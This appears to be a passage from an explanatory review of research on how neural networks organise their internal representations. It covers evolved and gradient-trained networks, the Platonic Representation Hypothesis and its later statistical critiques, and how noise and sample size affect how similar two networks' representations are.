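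One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose their favourite pictures and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. Kumar and colleagues built a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks' skulls looked identical.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Changing a weight generally distorted the whole picture.

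Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides separately instead of reusing one mechanism, and entangled because changing one part disturbs unrelated parts. They also found similar disorder in combinations of units, so a poor choice of directions probably doesn't explain the result.

The comparison shows that two networks can compute the same function with very different internal organisations. It is weaker evidence about what a loss does, because the evolved network was never trained on the pixel loss. People selected its ancestors over many generations, which favours networks that produce interesting pictures when changed slightly. Training a network to draw a single skull also does little to encourage mechanisms that are shared between tasks. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly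 that gradient descent need not always produce fractured representations.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports a counterexample in transformers trained to predict the next token in sequences generated by several independent hidden processes. The transformers represented each process in a separate part of their activation space, even when they had enough dimensions to represent every combination jointly.

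Later experiments suggest that this organisation affects how much a network forgets when it is retrained. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) built networks by hand to compute |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In such a network, a single weight can set the slope on both sides of zero. They repeatedly trained these networks and ordinary ones on a different slope and then on the original, using only positive inputs, and measured how much the error on negative inputs had grown. The hand-built networks forgot much less, as did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with pictures. The advantage depended on the new data fitting the network's existing organisation, and too large a change of slope could still break the symmetry.

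In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce better organisation by adding a term to the loss. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations, and the added term raises the first network's loss when the reconstruction is poor. On a Picbreeder butterfly, this gave more regular hidden patterns with almost the same output.

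They also trained transformers on division modulo 97, a task in which networks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones. With both the extra term and weight decay, the median run learned to solve new examples in about a twelfth of the steps that weight decay alone required. That figure excludes the training of the second network.

### The case for convergence

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks have less freedom to learn different features as they improve. The hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind what we perceive.

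Huh and colleagues compared two networks by finding each input's k nearest neighbours in each network's representation, then calculating the average fraction of neighbours that the two networks shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models processed the captions, and the vision models processed the images. Better language models shared more nearest neighbours with the vision models.

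"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks come to learn similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to reach a common optimum, and a bias toward simplicity narrows the choice among solutions that fit equally well.

They also proved convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one caption. Certain contrastive losses then lead to embeddings whose dot product is, up to a constant,

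K(a, b) = ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If two events occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, K is ln 10, or about 2.3, whether the network sees their images or their captions. Real captions omit most of what is in an image, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly.

The measured agreement was also modest. The highest score between language and vision models was 0.16, meaning about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01, and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates major differences or strong agreement obscured by noise.

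### What later tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can seem more similar to each other for purely statistical reasons. Centred kernel alignment, which compares whole patterns of similarity, gives unrelated representations a positive score that grows with their number of dimensions. With 1,024 inputs and an effective dimension of 100 in each network, that score is about 0.1. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

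Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, repeated the whole procedure, and used the resulting scores to set a threshold for chance agreement. After this correction, the correlation between centred kernel alignment and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement of inputs.

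Shi and colleagues dispute the second half of that conclusion. The layers with the highest effective dimension can set the threshold even if they aren't the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 models, correcting the best match turned a rising trend with model size (rank correlation 0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four model families, so they consider global convergence an open question. The trends are also fragile, since changing only how the activations were rescaled reversed the trend for both measures at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models.

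Measured agreement also depends on the number of inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set from which neighbours could come from 1,024 items to 15 million. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Both models may match a photograph of a car to the only other car in a small set, but among millions of items the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set's size. Koepke and colleagues therefore conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also found that the newest language models no longer followed the trend of agreement rising with ability when ability was measured by reasoning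 benchmarks.

Some of that fall comes from scale, since comparing the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than comparing the ten nearest out of 1,024. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also describes agreement between vision and language models as dependent on the scale of measurement. But pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored much higher on the finer test, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

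The closest comparison to a fixed-loss test uses copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds. Shi and colleagues' fitted trends imply that as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384, agreement on nearest neighbours fell by about 4% for these copies, 58% for pairs of different vision models and 91% for vision models paired with language models. So training the same model again on the same task largely reproduced even its fine-grained neighbourhoods, although the test covered only four pairs.

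### Noise and sample size

Performance is an unreliable guide to how similar two networks are. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, calculated the similarity for pairs of two-layer linear networks, each trained on its own noisy sample from the same source. Let α be the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, and S the variance of the true weights divided by that of the noise. The correlation between the directions that the two hidden layers respond to is

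ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1

| Examples per input (α) | ρ with S = 1 | ρ with S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Reducing the noise in the data always makes the networks more alike, but adding more data can temporarily have the opposite effect. At α = 1, each network can only just fit its examples exactly, including the noise. The inputs in the sample barely vary along some directions, and fitting the noise there requires large weights that differ between samples.

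Umar and Laio found the same dip in ReLU networks and in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, though similarity didn't fall to zero. Random label errors reduced similarity at every sample size. In the linear networks with more examples than inputs, strengthening the signal made the representations more similar without changing the test error. With very few examples, a stronger signal made them more similar while the test error rose.

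### When the two bodies of evidence conflict

Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. Rotating a hidden layer preserves every distance, so it leaves Huh and colleagues' shared-neighbour score at 1. But Bau and colleagues found that rotating a layer in AlexNet left far fewer concepts with a matching unit. Two networks could therefore have a perfect shared-neighbour score even if their individual units respond to different things. The score also compares finished representations, whereas Kumar and colleagues examined how the network computes them and what happens when a weight changes.

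The inputs also differ, since a similarity score averages over ordinary photographs or captions, while D'Amour and colleagues found their largest differences on pictures unlike the training data. Two networks could share nearly all their neighbours on ordinary photographs but few on those less familiar pictures. Agreement also doesn't imply that the shared features are the intended ones. If every network sorts stars and moons by position, their representations may match closely, but all of them will fail when the shapes move.

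The same two networks can be similar by one measure but not by another. Shi and colleagues proved this for two contrastive losses in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, the networks agree on the order of all distances, but a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a temperature. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, but their similarity as measured by centred kernel alignment stays below 1. Actual vision and language models differ by more than this. After distances were rescaled and shifted, allowing any order-preserving change explained almost none of the remaining mismatch.

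Findings conflict over the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, which holds that better performance leads all networks to one representation. The linear networks trained without weight decay contradict it even for a single loss, since more data never made their distances match. The fine-grained differences between vision and language models also count against it, though they could still shrink as both kinds of model improve. Most of the evidence fits a weaker claim, that networks trained on similar, varied data come to represent the same ordinary inputs as broadly alike. This can be true even if the networks have fractured units, rely on shortcuts, or differ in their answers when the inputs change.
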